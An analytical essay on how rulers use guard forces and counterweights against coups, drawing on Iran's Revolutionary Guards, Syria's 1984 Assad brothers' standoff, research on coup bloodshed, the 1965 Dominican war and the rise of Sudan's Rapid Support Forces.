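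Many of those volunteers belonged to the Basij, a militia that grew out of Khomeini's call in November 1979 for an army of twenty million. The Guards took control of it in early 1981. It works much like a party militia, except that it recruits through mosques. After the war it turned to policing neighbourhoods, universities and workplaces. Members can get advantages in jobs and university admissions, so it must also attract people who care more about these benefits than about the revolution.

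The government taught and monitored belief in both the army and the Guards. Clerics in an ideological and political organisation taught the army's soldiers and reported on their officers, much as political commissars did in the Soviet army. The supreme leader put his own clerical representatives in the Guards. Separate counterintelligence offices watched each force. Iran also set up an intelligence ministry in the 1980s, and in 2009 the Guards expanded their own intelligence branch to rival it. A Guards officer plotting a coup would therefore have to hide it from his unit's cleric, counterintelligence and civilian agents, none of whom answered to his commander.

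These controls didn't make the Guards unanimous. In August 1994, units based near Qazvin reportedly refused to fire on rioters, and the government had to bring in other forces. Iran's leaders responded partly by giving specially trained Basij battalions more responsibility for riot control. Many Guardsmen also reportedly voted for the reformist Mohammad Khatami in the 1997 presidential election.

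### The letter to President Khatami

In July 1999, after a raid on a Tehran University dormitory, students led the largest protests since the revolution. Twenty-four senior Guards commanders then wrote to President Khatami, warning that their patience was running out and that they would not stand by if he failed to act. Conservative newspapers published the letter. The signatories included Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, who is now the speaker of Iran's parliament.

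The letter wasn't a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition, because the commanders threatened action without taking any. They also claimed to be defending the supreme leader, who outranks the president. Khatami stayed in office and won re-election in 2001, but he had learned that the Guards would set limits on what he could do. Ali Alfoneh, a scholar of the Guards, told The New Arab that they had long treated their mandate to defend the Islamic Republic as a licence to intervene in politics. Giving a guard its own mission carries this risk, because a force that protects a revolution can decide for itself that the revolution is in danger, without waiting for the ruler's order as an obedient bodyguard would.

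The Guards and the Basij have since helped put down several rounds of protest. Human rights groups say the authorities killed more than 400 protesters in late 2022 and early 2023. In January 2026 the government killed thousands, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran is functioning without a supreme leader*. Repression on this scale also gives the Guards the same fear of a new government that Quinlivan saw in Iraq's security services, so observers cannot tell from the Guards' obedience how much they act out of belief and how much out of fear.

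### Business holdings

A third motive is money. *The wartime economic takeover of the Iranian state* (Jalilvand, 2026) traces this motive to the end of the Iraq war in 1988, after which President Rafsanjani gave the Guards' engineers reconstruction work to use their skills and keep them out of politics. The Guards later gained contracts through political patronage under President Ahmadinejad and took over projects that foreign companies had abandoned because of sanctions. Their networks became strong in construction, oil and petrochemicals, ports, telecommunications and banking.

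Sanctions made the Guards more valuable to the state because the Guards knew how to get around them. Jalilvand argues that they now collect hard currency that nominally belongs to the state, and that the state depends on them for revenue in important ways. The war that began in 2026 has made them more valuable still, because damage to industry and transport creates work for their engineers and the American blockade increases the need for smugglers. The Guards also control the force that backs Iran's plan to charge ships for using the Strait of Hormuz. Upper estimates put the possible income at several dozen billion dollars a year, though in June it was unclear whether Iran would collect much of it.

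Their business interests give Guards commanders more to lose from a revolution, or from a deal that opened Iran to foreign competitors, so they should defend the system harder. These interests do less to bind them to any particular leader. A ruler can threaten to stop paying guards who live on his wages, but this threat is weak against guards who help finance his government.

### Fighting on after the leader's death

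Reuters' *Iran's Revolutionary Guards take wartime lead, ensuring harder line, sources say*, a report from March 2026, describes heavy losses in the Guards' command. Israeli strikes in 2025 killed their overall commander and the heads of their intelligence, aerospace and economic units. On 28 February 2026, American and Israeli strikes killed the next commander, Mohammad Pakpour, and the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. Ahmad Vahidi then took over the Guards.

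The Guards kept fighting. They had planned for such losses, and a deputy defence minister said that every commander had named successors three ranks down. They had been decentralising for nearly twenty years, after watching Iraq's army collapse during the American invasion of 2003. Each province was supposed to be able to defend itself and stay under government control even if it was cut off from Tehran.

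The Guards' persistence suggests that loyalty to a cause and an organisation can survive the loss of a ruler better than loyalty to one man or family. But they were under foreign attack, which tends to unite soldiers, and they had good reason to fear what a new government would do to them. The country was also without a leader for only eight days. On 8 March the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who choose the supreme leader, picked Khamenei's son Mojtaba, who had close ties to the Guards.

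### The case that the Guards direct the leader

Mojtaba Khamenei was seriously injured in the strike that killed his father and had still not appeared in public by late November. In April, Reuters' *Iran’s Guards Seize Wartime Power, Blunting Supreme Leader’s Role* (2026) cited three people familiar with internal deliberations who said he mostly legitimised decisions his generals had made. He owed them his position, since they had pushed aside pragmatists and backed him. The analyst Arash Azizi thought important agreements probably went through him but couldn't see him overruling the people running the war.

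In November, Hindustan Times described a group of six men, all from the Supreme National Security Council, who made the main decisions together. President Masoud Pezeshkian, one of the six, had told CBS much the same, whereas most other accounts rely on unnamed sources. Digi24's *Cine conduce cu adevărat Iranul?* (2026) reports a different list of six from the German scholar Reinhard Schulze, who cautioned that he was assessing informal power and had no proof of an official body. Four men appear on both lists, all with backgrounds in the Guards: Vahidi, Ghalibaf, the security council's secretary Mohsen Rezaei, and the chief of the general staff, Ali Abdollahi. The Hindustan Times list adds the president and foreign minister, while Schulze's adds the head of the judiciary and Hossein Taeb, who commands the Basij.

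Taeb's position makes it harder to treat the Guards as a single actor. He is a cleric who once ran their intelligence branch and reportedly pressed other clerics to elect Mojtaba. His men have held nightly rallies in city squares and given rifles to loyalists. According to Hindustan Times, he is largely outside the six-man group's control. Schulze calls the arrangement a cartel of groups with partly different interests rather than a classic military junta.

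### The case that they still serve him

Formal authority remains with the supreme leader. Outlook India's *Who Runs Iran As Mojtaba Khamenei Continues To Rule From The Shadows?* points out that under Article 176 of the constitution, the security council's decisions take effect only when he confirms them. Nobody has officially declared him unable to serve. On 9 November Pezeshkian said that Mojtaba had instructed officials to negotiate an end to the state of "neither war nor peace" with the United States.

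Mojtaba's appointments are stronger evidence because they involve the Guards' own commanders. Sharifi, in *Iran's Khamenei Rebuilds A Command Structure Gutted By War*, counts six military appointments within 48 hours in August. Reuters' *Who is Iran's Mohsen Rezaei, the hardliner appointed to key security role?* (2026) reports that Rezaei, a close ally of the leader, replaced Mohammad Bagher Zolqadr at the security council after only about five months. The Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix, in *伊朗高层换血，革命卫队更强势了？* (2026), interprets the changes as Mojtaba building his own power base from his father's generation of Guards commanders. According to a story circulating among hardliners, Pezeshkian resisted Rezaei's appointment until the leader named Rezaei as his representative on the council.

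But Zolqadr was a Guards veteran too, and he became Mojtaba's political adviser. Both a leader consolidating power and a group of generals using his signature would have reason to appoint men like Rezaei. The planned reform of the intelligence ministry is just as ambiguous. The Levant Files' *Iran's Wartime Power Shift* (2026) reports that Ghalibaf credited the reform to Mojtaba, and that it would strengthen the leader's oversight of the ministry. It would also allow a non-cleric to become minister, a change that Hindustan Times had listed two weeks earlier among the decisions requiring the six men's consent.

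Dismissing a commander whom the others wanted to keep, or imposing a peace agreement they opposed, would be better evidence that Mojtaba controlled the generals, but no such case is public. For the spring of 2026, the evidence that the generals were in charge seems stronger, because their leader was injured, new and indebted to them. The August appointments make this less certain for the second half of the year, but they don't show that he could win a dispute with the generals.

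The Guards also have reasons to keep a supreme leader even if they can ignore him. Their legal mandate and much of their claim to obedience rest on a revolution that put a cleric at the head of the state. General Tiani could declare himself ruler of Niger, but a Guards commander who did the same would be abolishing the office his men had sworn to protect. Their ideology may therefore restrain them from an open coup but do little to stop them from governing in the leader's name. Such a change would not appear in lists of coup attempts, because foreign strikes killed the last leader and nobody has overthrown his successor. The Guards would look like a complete success in a study that counted only coups, even if they had taken power from the ruler they were supposed to protect, which is the danger described by the guardianship dilemma.

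## Balancing guards against one another in Syria

Kinship and shared belief give a guard's commander reasons to stay loyal, but a ruler also needs a way to stop him if he rebels. One way is to keep several guard forces under separate commanders, so the ruler can use the others against any one that rebels. President Hafez al-Assad of Syria, who seized power in November 1970, relied on this arrangement. In 1984 his brother, who commanded the largest guard, tried to take power, and the other guards and part of the army opposed him.

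### More guards, more commanders

Extra guards can make a ruler less likely to fall but more likely to face an armed challenge from his own guards. Suppose that over ten years each guard commander has a 10% chance of turning against the ruler, whatever the other commanders do. A ruler with one guard has a 10% chance of losing power to it. If he has three equal guards, two loyal ones can defeat the third, so he loses power only if at least two turn, and the chance of that is 2.8%. But the chance that at least one turns is 27%, nearly three times the chance with a single guard.

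The example assumes that the loyal guards will fight, but as Böhmelt and Pilster pointed out, each would rather leave the fighting to the other. It also assumes that the commanders turn against the ruler independently. If half of each commander's 10% chance of turning came from a cause that would turn them all at once, the ruler's risk would be nearly 6% instead of 2.8%. Dividing the troops raises a country's effective number of forces, but that number doesn't reflect whether the commanders have the same reasons to rebel.

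Syria's important commanders had much in common. Most were Alawites, members of a religious minority that made up 10 to 13% of the population and feared the Sunni Muslim majority. In the CIA's *Article in the National Intelligence Daily* of 1980, US intelligence analysts rated the two main guard forces as the most loyal troops in the country, but warned that this loyalty could crumble if the Alawite elite agreed that Hafez al-Assad had to go.

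The journalist Patrick Seale, who later wrote Hafez's biography, described another weakness in *Assad tries to clean up his regime* in July 1984. He wrote that Syria had many special forces, "each holding the other in check", and that this system had let senior officers build up private baronies in politics and commerce. A ruler can't easily punish a general for smuggling if he needs him to balance the other generals.

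### The Defense Companies

Hafez's younger brother Rifaat commanded the largest of these forces, the Defense Companies, whose main job was to prevent coups. According to the CIA's *Syria* (1983), they and a smaller anti-tank unit under another relative trained to protect a coup's usual targets in Damascus, such as radio stations, military headquarters and leading officials. The CIA concluded that a single brigade from outside the city could no longer carry out a coup, though this had often happened in the 1950s.

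Estimates of the Defense Companies' size vary more than threefold, but even the lowest would make them a parallel army. Time's *His Brother's Keeper* gives 15,000 troops and 280 tanks, Seale gives more than 30,000 troops and about 400 tanks, and MERIP's *Cadres Guns and Money* (1985) gives 50,000 troops. Some of the gap may depend on whether the count includes reserves.

Time reports that in 1982 they executed about 100 air force officers who had tried to stage a coup. In February of that year, about 8,000 of them helped crush an uprising led by the Muslim Brotherhood in the city of Hama. Government forces shelled rebel districts, then spent weeks shooting and arresting people. The CIA thought they had killed as many as 10,000 civilians. Time gives that figure as a minimum, and some other estimates are far higher.

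In November 1970, Rifaat had also sent tanks into Damascus to help replace the president with Hafez, according to New Lines' *A Once Powerful Patriarch Returns to an Unrecognizable Syria*. Yet in August 1983, CIA analysts saw "no obvious contender for power" and thought the brothers' public differences were largely for show. They expected any serious threat to come from Alawite factions in the military, and one emerged from those factions within three months.

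### The president falls ill

Hafez had a severe heart attack in mid-November 1983. From hospital he appointed a committee of senior officials, headed by the prime minister, to run the country, and left his brother off it. New Lines reports that he also formed a secret committee of military commanders, including Ali Duba, the head of military intelligence, and Ali Haydar, the head of the Special Forces, an elite commando force.

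Rifaat considered himself the natural heir. Abdul Halim Khaddam, then foreign minister and a member of the governing committee, claimed that Rifaat invited army officers to his office and that most of them pledged to accept him in his brother's place (Hamidi 2024, *When Hafez al-Assad fell ill, Rifaat acted as a "legitimate heir"*). Some members of the party leadership also supported him. Khaddam names three generals who refused: Duba; Ibrahim Safi, who commanded the troops in Lebanon; and Adnan Makhlouf of the Republican Guard, a separate force that protected the president.

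Khaddam was Rifaat's rival and had reason to exaggerate a danger he had helped to overcome. But the pledges are plausible, because the officers risked little by making them. Nobody knew whether Hafez would live, and an officer could promise to back Rifaat as the next president without promising to help him overthrow Hafez.

Rifaat's opponents also prepared for a fight. By Khaddam's account, military intelligence smuggled anti-tank weapons from units outside Damascus to the Republican Guard. The army put an air base on alert and moved several divisions to the outskirts of the capital, where they surrounded the Defense Companies holding the main roads. According to New Lines, the head of the Defense Companies' own security branch was passing intelligence to Hafez.

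### The standoff in Damascus

Rifaat's men put up posters of him in Damascus, some over pictures of the president. In February 1984 he deployed his units around the city. According to Country Studies' *1982–1987 Political Developments*, Haydar's Special Forces, Makhlouf's Republican Guard and the army's Third Armoured Division under General Shafiq Fayyad confronted them. There were skirmishes, with some shooting near the presidential palace.

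Hafez had recovered enough by March to intervene. On 11 March he appointed three vice presidents, including Rifaat and Khaddam. The new post gave Rifaat little beyond a title, and Hafez wanted him to give up command of the Defense Companies in return. The Soviet Union, Syria's main arms supplier, sent the Politburo member Heydar Aliyev to Damascus that week. Aliyev later wrote that he had talked with Hafez for eight hours.

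On 30 March Rifaat ordered his troops into the capital, and Haydar's commandos took up positions against Rifaat's tanks. Haydar reportedly refused to change sides because he owed his position to Hafez. Seale thought a battle would have caused immense destruction.

Hafez then went to see his brother. In the best-known version of the meeting, from Seale's biography *Asad: The Struggle for the Middle East*, Hafez asked Rifaat whether he wanted to overthrow the regime and told him, "Here I am. I am the regime." They argued for an hour, and Rifaat gave way when Hafez promised to restore trust between them.

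This story favours Hafez, the winner. Seale could have learned of a private conversation only from the brothers or people close to them, and he had unusually good access to Hafez. Accounts of the meeting also differ. Seale places it at Rifaat's home, with the brothers' mother in the house, while Al Majalla's *Rifaat Assad's death in exile is justice denied* (2026) places it at Rifaat's military headquarters. The defence minister, Mustafa Tlass, wrote in a memoir that Hafez went alone and left orders to attack Rifaat's forces if he was not back within an hour. Others say Hafez took his son Bassel.

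Much of the evidence that Rifaat meant to seize power also comes from his opponents. Al Majalla and New Lines report that his orders on 30 March were to take over the country, but both draw heavily on Khaddam and Tlass. Rifaat claimed that he could have destroyed Damascus and had chosen not to. This was a coup attempt under Powell and Thyne's definition if the orders were as his opponents described, but it was closer to armed bargaining if he moved his troops only to keep his command or improve his terms.

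### Why the brothers' forces did not fight it out

Hafez's recovery probably did most to prevent a battle. In November the officers had to guess who would be the next president, and Rifaat had more troops in Damascus than anyone else. By the end of March they had to choose between Rifaat and a president who was back at work. Each commander could expect most of the others to choose Hafez, and so had reason to choose him too. Most officers also hated Rifaat, according to MERIP, which describes him as the most despised man in Syria.

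The opposing guards gave Hafez time to recover. If the Defense Companies had been the only armed force in the capital, Rifaat could have taken over in November or February. By the end of March he would have had to fight commandos with anti-tank weapons inside the city and armoured divisions outside it. Part of this opposition came from the regular army, as in Ethiopia when the Imperial Bodyguard rebelled in 1960, so the case doesn't show that the other guards could have stopped Rifaat alone.

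Hafez also made it fairly easy for Rifaat to give in by offering him safe passage abroad without arrest and letting him remain vice president. Al Majalla, drawing on Khaddam, reports that Rifaat received about $500 million, most of it from a Libyan loan. Money paid in advance avoids the commitment problem, and family ties may have made the rest of the offer easier to believe.

The crisis may have ended less peacefully than the story of the brothers' meeting suggests. According to Country Studies, Hafez had a relapse in early May, and Rifaat again surrounded the broadcasting stations and placed missiles on the mountain above Damascus. The Defense Companies and Special Forces then fought each other for a week in the city of Latakia, in the Alawites' home province, leaving nine officers and about 200 soldiers dead. The other accounts of 1984 do not mention this fighting. If it took place, the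 guards avoided a battle in the capital but not elsewhere.

On 28 May Hafez put Rifaat, Haydar and Fayyad on the same plane to Moscow, along with dozens of other officers and officials. He presented the trip as a diplomatic mission. It removed the leaders of both sides, so the generals who had saved Hafez could not take over Rifaat's position. Rifaat went on to Geneva, while Haydar and Fayyad waited in Bulgaria.

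### Breaking up the largest guard

Hafez began dismantling the Defense Companies while their commander, Rifaat, was away. By August 1984 he had sent their reserves home and taken away a missile battalion and an intelligence bureau, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Hafez Assad, back in control in Syria, takes measures to cut power of rivals*. He moved many of the remaining troops to the regular army, which MERIP says left 10,000 men in the Companies. When Rifaat tried to pass the command to a relative by marriage, Hafez gave it to a loyalist instead. The remaining force eventually joined the army as Unit 569 and later became the Fourth Armoured Division.

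Rifaat came home that November, but The Christian Science Monitor's *Syrian exile is back, but. . . not as before* reported that he no longer had his old power base. He later spent decades in Europe and died in the United Arab Emirates in January 2026.

His rivals did better. The Christian Science Monitor reported in August 1984 that most of those involved had returned, some to their old jobs. MERIP says that Hafez demoted Fayyad and reorganised his division, but Fayyad was commanding it in the early 1990s, so the demotion can't have lasted. Haydar kept the Special Forces until July 1994, when Hafez dismissed and arrested him. Bassel, whom Hafez had been preparing for the presidency, had died in a car crash that January. This reopened the succession, and Haydar was in a position to block a new heir, as he had blocked an earlier one.

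Seale reported in 1984 that Hafez intended to rebuild the army as a unified force and simplify the security services. Country Studies says that he grouped the army's divisions into corps, which put another layer of command between field units and politics. But he and his son Bashar, who succeeded him in 2000, kept separate guards. The Republican Guard took over much of the Defense Companies' role, and New Lines' *The Passing of a Syrian General Famed for Brutality* describes how it and the Fourth Division came to dwarf the Special Forces. Bashar's brother Maher commanded Rifaat's old positions in the hills around Damascus. Bashar thus relied on a brother with a strong guard near the capital, as Hafez had, though Maher is not known to have challenged him.

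### The guards in December 2024

The civil war that began in 2011 drew these guards away from their original task. The Fourth Division was supposed to secure Damascus, as the Defense Companies had before it. According to the Middle East Institute, the government sent the division all over the country because it lacked confidence in the regular army, which many Sunni officers had deserted. In 2023 the Danish Immigration Service's *Syria* listed the Special Forces, the Fourth Division, the Republican Guard and the 25th Division as special or elite forces.

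On 27 November 2024, rebels based in the north-western province of Idlib began an offensive and took Aleppo within days. Government troops fought for several days north of Hama, but the rebels captured that city on 5 December and entered Damascus on 8 December. Bashar fled to Moscow, and the guards did not defend the capital.

Rebels from outside the state overthrew Bashar al-Assad, so his fall was not a coup and doesn't show that the guards failed to prevent one. No coup removed either Assad in 54 years, though Syria was once known for coups. The guards alone don't explain this, because the Assads also relied on informers, purges, patronage and Alawite recruitment.

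The collapse is better evidence that fear does not always make guards fight. Alawite guardsmen had good reason to fear a government of Sunni rebels. In the earlier invented example, that fear would have made them resist unless defeat was certain, but the example left out the possibility of escape. A guardsman who can take off his uniform or cross a border has a better option than fighting for a losing president, and nobody will reward him for resisting once the president has fled.

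It is less clear whether balancing the guards against one another made Syria easier to conquer. Separate forces find it harder to fight together, as in Saudi Arabia, and favouring guards over ordinary soldiers gives the soldiers less reason to hold the provinces. But much the same arrangement had survived thirteen years of civil war, with help from Iran, Russia and the Lebanese militia Hezbollah. By late 2024 Israel had badly weakened Hezbollah, Russia was fighting in Ukraine, and years of war and poverty had worn down Syria's soldiers. A unified army in that condition might have collapsed too. To separate these causes, researchers would need to know what orders the guard commanders received in the last days, and whether they refused to fight or were still waiting for instructions when Bashar left.

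## Whether counterweights make coups bloodier

Counterweights might make coups bloodier because they give the army a rival force to fight in the capital. In Addis Ababa in 1960, the Imperial Bodyguard and the army fought, and hundreds of people died. But in 1984, Syria's rival guards faced each other in Damascus without a battle for the city.

Whether counterweights make coups bloodier depends on which deaths one counts. Soldiers and bystanders may die during the coup attempt, usually within a day or two. The attempt may grow into a civil war, in which two organised sides keep fighting for weeks or years. The government may also kill civilians who had no part in any coup, either after an attempt or in years without one.

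### When both sides choose to fight

Coup plotters have reason to avoid killing soldiers, because they want to take over a working army and killing makes enemies inside it. Officers defending the ruler have similar reasons to hold back if they expect to serve alongside the plotters' men afterward.

Adding the plotters to the earlier invented example shows why a guard may be different. In that example, an army officer resisted the coup only if he put its chance of success, p, below about 7%, while a guard officer resisted if he put it below 50%. Suppose the plotters have already moved, and they value success at 1, an early surrender at −1.5 and defeat after a battle at −2. Fighting on is worth p − 2(1 − p), or 3p − 2, so they prefer it to surrender if p is above about 17%.

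If both sides agree on p, the plotters' chance of winning, the plotters and the army officers never fight each other, because the officers give way when p is above 7% and the plotters give up when it is below 17%. But the plotters and the guard will both fight whenever p is between 17% and 50%. The guard expects to lose its place if the coup succeeds, so it fights at odds that an army officer would not accept.

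Better terms for the losers can prevent the battle. If the ruler offers exile and a pension that make surrender worth −0.5 to the plotters, they fight on only when p is above 50%, and by then the guard has given up. Hafez al-Assad's offer to his brother probably worked this way. Disagreement about p can cause a battle. If army officers think the coup has a 5% chance and the plotters think it has a 30% chance, both will fight even without a guard.

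### Deaths in 377 coup attempts

In *Will there be blood?*, De Bruin (2019) collected data on deaths in 377 coup attempts between 1950 and 2017. Just under half involved deaths. She then tested which features of rulers and plotters predict bloodshed.

Coups against military regimes were less violent than coups against civilian dictatorships. De Bruin argues that military rulers are better at estimating a coup's chances and more sensitive to the harmful consequences of using force against one. They also tend to fare better after losing power than other dictators do, so they have less reason to hold on to it by any means. In the invented example, they would be closer to agreeing with the plotters about p and would have a better alternative to fighting.

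Coups led by senior officers were also less bloody than those led by junior officers and enlisted men. This fits Singh's account of coups from the top, because a general who already commands most of the army can make resistance look pointless.

Coups against rulers with counterweights were no more violent than coups against rulers without them. De Bruin had expected otherwise. In De Bruin (2016), *How Coups Escalate to Civil War*, she described one aim of the project as documenting a link between the number of security forces and the violence of coup attempts. The negative result is more credible because she had no obvious reason to want it.

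The result is still surprising, because she argues that counterweights defeat coups by resisting them. A little resistance may often be enough. If a guard's first shots persuade the plotters that they will lose, the guard may prevent a longer, more confused struggle in which more people would have died. Another possible explanation is that the average combines guards that fight for the ruler with forces that do not. Ghana's police joined the coup of 1966, and the Dominican police ran away in 1965. Plotters who fear a guard may also wait until the ruler is abroad, when they have less reason to storm the palace.

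The test of counterbalancing could also have missed a modest effect. De Bruin's data on security forces cover 1960 to 2010, so if she used them here, the test included fewer than 377 coup attempts.

### From a coup attempt to a civil war

By one estimate, 22% of civil wars between 1946 and 2011 began in coups or mass defections from the military. In 2016, De Bruin estimated that about 25% of civil wars began when the security forces split after a failed coup. Her figure is higher even though her category is narrower, so the two estimates probably rely on different lists of wars. By either estimate, a substantial minority of civil wars start within the state.

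This does not mean that coups often lead to civil war. If there were 150 civil wars in the period, 22% would be 33 wars. Powell and Thyne's full list has 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, so even if all 33 wars had begun with a coup, only about one in fourteen attempts would have led to one.

De Bruin argues that escalation is most likely where several independent forces are stationed near the places that a coup must seize. Each force has its own commander, barracks and weapons, so the side that loses on the first day can keep fighting. According to The Strategy Bridge's summary of her book, coup attempts are not particularly likely to cause civil wars, but an armed counterweight makes this more likely. This finding needs more caution than her finding about which coups succeed. Few attempts escalate, so reclassifying a handful of wars could change an estimate considerably, and Gutmann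 describes the book's case studies as illustrating the risk.

Counterweights could make coup attempts more likely to escalate into civil war even though they don't make the typical attempt more violent. Suppose that 4% of attempts become civil wars without a counterweight and 8% do with one. That is four more wars per 100 attempts. The other 92 attempts may be no bloodier than before, and the share with any deaths would hardly change, but the four extra wars could kill more people than all the other attempts combined. A war between an army and its counterweight can also begin long after they carried out a coup together, as Sudan's did in 2023, and a study of deaths during coup attempts would miss it.

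### The Dominican Republic in 1963 and 1965

De Bruin illustrates escalation with two Dominican coups less than two years apart. On 25 September 1963 the armed forces overthrew Juan Bosch, the elected president, without bloodshed. One of the coup's leaders was Colonel Elías Wessin y Wessin of the Armed Forces Training Center (CEFA, from its Spanish initials). Despite its name, CEFA was a counterweight. Rafael Trujillo, the dictator until his assassination in 1961, had made it independent so that it could protect his family and watch the army, navy and air force. It had nearly 2,000 infantry, with tanks and artillery that the regular units lacked.

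On 24 April 1965 young officers rebelled against Donald Reid Cabral's government. *Hope Denied* (Gleijeses 2014) calls the coup unusual because the officers wanted to restore Bosch rather than rule. They arrested Reid the next day, which would have decided most coups, but Wessin and the air force refused to accept Bosch's return. Aircraft attacked the presidential palace, the rebels armed civilians, and on 27 April soldiers and armed crowds drove back CEFA's tanks at the bridge into the capital.

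American troops landed on 28 April. The rebels then held the centre of Santo Domingo for four months while American and government forces occupied the rest of the country. A provisional government took office in September. Estimates of Dominicans killed generally range from about 2,000 to 3,000.

CEFA existed in both years, so its presence cannot explain the difference, but it took a different side in each. In 1963 Wessin was one of the plotters, and Bosch had no other force willing to fight for him. In 1965 the plotters wanted to bring back Bosch, whom Wessin had overthrown, and they could hardly have convinced Wessin that they would leave him in command of the country's tanks. A counterweight seems to make a coup bloodier when the plotters have excluded it and it expects to suffer if they win.

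Other differences between the two coups may matter as much. In 1965, thousands of civilians took to the streets to restore an elected president, and the rebels armed them. The regular forces were also split. EBSCO's *Civil War of the Dominican Republic* describes the two sides as Bosch's followers and units of the army and air force, so there would probably have been some fighting even without CEFA. U.S. intervention may also have prolonged the war, since Wessin's side was losing when the Americans arrived and the rebels might otherwise have won within days.

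A better comparison would be a coup against Reid that did not threaten Wessin. Some senior army officers were plotting one, to bring back a different former president or set up a junta, but the younger officers acted first. If Wessin had let the senior officers succeed without a fight, that would have been good evidence that his own prospects determined whether there was a war.

### Weaker performance in war

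In a Hamilton College interview, *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*, De Bruin said that counterbalancing can also weaken a country's military and encourage repression. Pilster and Böhmelt (2011) argue in *Coup-Proofing and Military Effectiveness in Interstate Wars, 1967–99* that coup-proofing weakens a military by leaving soldiers with poorer leadership and less initiative, and by making it harder to coordinate different units. They therefore expected an army to do worse the more its government had coup-proofed compared with the enemy's, and tested this against battlefield outcomes from 1967 to 1999.

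The comparison with the enemy matters because two badly coordinated armies can fight on equal terms, as Iran and Iraq did for much of the 1980s. Coup-proofing in this argument covers all the methods that rulers use against their officers, including constant rotation and promotion for loyalty, which would damage leadership even in a country with no second force. A counterweight most directly harms coordination, since its commanders and the army's commanders answer to different people.

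Iraq in 2003 had all of these problems. Saddam Hussein allowed only an inner guard, the Special Republican Guard, to operate inside Baghdad and kept the rest of the Republican Guard outside the city. Commanders needed permission to move their troops and could not freely coordinate with neighbouring units. These rules made sense as protection against a coup, but they were disastrous when American armoured forces attacked. However, the United States had beaten Iraq easily in 1991 and had complete control of the air, so a better organised army would probably have lost too, though more slowly.

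The collapse at Mosul in June 2014 is harder to blame on the enemy's strength. Perhaps 1,500 Islamic State fighters took the city from soldiers and police who, on paper, outnumbered them many times over. Prime Minister Nouri al-Maliki had bypassed the normal chain of command and appointed senior officers for their loyalty, and corruption had left units with many soldiers who existed only on the payroll. The Counter Terrorism Service, an elite force that answered to the prime minister outside the defence ministry, fought much better and later led the recapture of Mosul, so being separate from the army did not make it ineffective. Keeping it separate did little, however, to help the units that fled.

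A weak army can also leave a ruler exposed to rebels. Sudduth (2016), in *Coup-proofing and civil war*, explains that leaders face threats from inside and outside the regime, and that measures against one may increase the other. Powell (2014), in *Trading coups for civil war*, points out that coups became rarer in Africa as rulers built up their defences against them, but civil wars continued. He gives the example of the M23 rebellion in the Democratic Republic of Congo, which began when soldiers deserted the army in 2012. A president may reasonably prefer a distant rebellion to a strong army in his capital, though the people living near the rebellion suffer most from that choice.

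### Harsher repression

The main argument about repression comes from the political scientist Sheena Greitens's *Dictators and Their Secret Police*, a study of Taiwan, South Korea and the Philippines. She argues that dictators must choose between security services designed to prevent coups and services designed to manage the population. A ruler who mainly fears a coup divides his services and recruits from a narrow group he trusts. The services arrest and kill more people indiscriminately because competing agencies that don't share information are bad at finding the opponents they want, and officers from a narrow group know little about everyone else.

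In Taiwan, violence fell after the government brought its competing agencies under tighter central control in the 1950s. In the Philippines, President Ferdinand Marcos did the opposite, favouring relatives and men from his home region, and violence grew. Changes within one country are stronger evidence than comparisons between countries, but the threats these governments faced also changed. Taiwan's government had defeated most of its underground communist opponents by the mid-1950s, while Marcos faced a growing insurgency.

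Greitens studied internal security services, many of which had no troops to defend a palace. Her argument should apply most strongly to counterweights that also police civilians, such as Haiti's Tonton Macoutes or Iran's Basij. A regiment that guards only the palace gives a ruler less opportunity for repression, although he could deploy it elsewhere.

### Whether a failed coup costs fewer lives

A defender of counterweights could accept that they cause some bloody battles and still argue that successful coups are worse. Chile's coup of 1973 took the capital in a day, but the military government later killed or secretly abducted more than 3,000 people. Derpanopoulos, Frantz and colleagues found in *Are coups good for democracy?* that coups against dictatorships occasionally lead to democracy but more often to a new dictatorship, with more state violence.

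However, rulers who survive a coup attempt also take revenge. De Bruin notes that they often use the attempt to justify repressing their opponents, as President Erdoğan did after 2016 when he arrested political rivals and closed media organisations. *Deterring threats and settling scores* argues that the uncertainty after a coup leads governments to repress people in advance, to show strength, and to settle old scores. A ruler who survives a coup attempt has both motives. Some successful coups save lives. In 1974, Portuguese officers overthrew a dictatorship almost without bloodshed and soon ended its wars in Africa.

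A small increase in the risk of civil war could cancel out any lives a presidential guard saves by making coups less likely to succeed. The earlier estimate from Matthews's figures was that a guard lowers a coup's chance of success from 58% to 42%. Suppose that a successful coup leads to 500 deaths on average, including later repression, and a failed one to 100. The guard then saves 0.16 × 400 = 64 lives per attempt. If a civil war kills 5,000 people, raising the chance of one by only 1.3 percentage points would cancel this out. The 16-point difference is uncertain and the death tolls are invented, but the result would be similarly sensitive to rare wars with any realistic numbers.

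The calculation also leaves out violence by guards outside coup attempts. Syria's Defense Companies never had to fight a large army revolt in Damascus, but they helped kill thousands of civilians at Hama.

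## How Sudan's Rapid Support Forces became a rival army

Sudan's army has been at war since April 2023 with the Rapid Support Forces (RSF), a paramilitary that President Omar al-Bashir built up partly to protect himself from the army. The RSF started in 2013 with about 6,000 men under the intelligence service. Over the next ten years it gained its own income, recruits and foreign patrons. It also helped overthrow Bashir, which left it with no ruler to protect.

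### Militias from Darfur

In 2003, rebels from non-Arab groups in Darfur, Sudan's western region, took up arms against the government. Most of the army's foot soldiers came from poor outlying regions and had little interest in fighting for officers from the Nile valley. Bashir therefore armed militias of Arab camel herders, which became known as the Janjaweed, and let them pillage instead of paying them. *The Republic of Kadamol* (Craze and Makawi, 2025) puts the death toll from violence, hunger and disease by 2005 at 300,000. One of the young Janjaweed commanders was Mohamed Hamdan Dagalo, known as Hemedti.

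The militias were cheap but unreliable. When a peace agreement in 2006 called for them to disarm, Hemedti's faction was among those that revolted, according to the political scientist Brandon Bolte. The government eventually won him back with weapons, money and a post as security adviser to a provincial governor.

Bashir also distrusted his generals, especially after Darfur rebels drove to the edge of Khartoum in 2008 without the army intercepting them. In mid-2013 the government formed the RSF from former Janjaweed and put it under the National Intelligence and Security Service (NISS) instead of the army. Human Rights Watch says the RSF was formed to defeat rebels, and documented its men burning villages and raping and executing villagers in Darfur in 2014 and 2015. But the RSF had also helped crush protests in Khartoum in 2013. Because it was outside army command and had men in the capital,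 it met De Bruin's criteria for a counterweight, whatever its original purpose.

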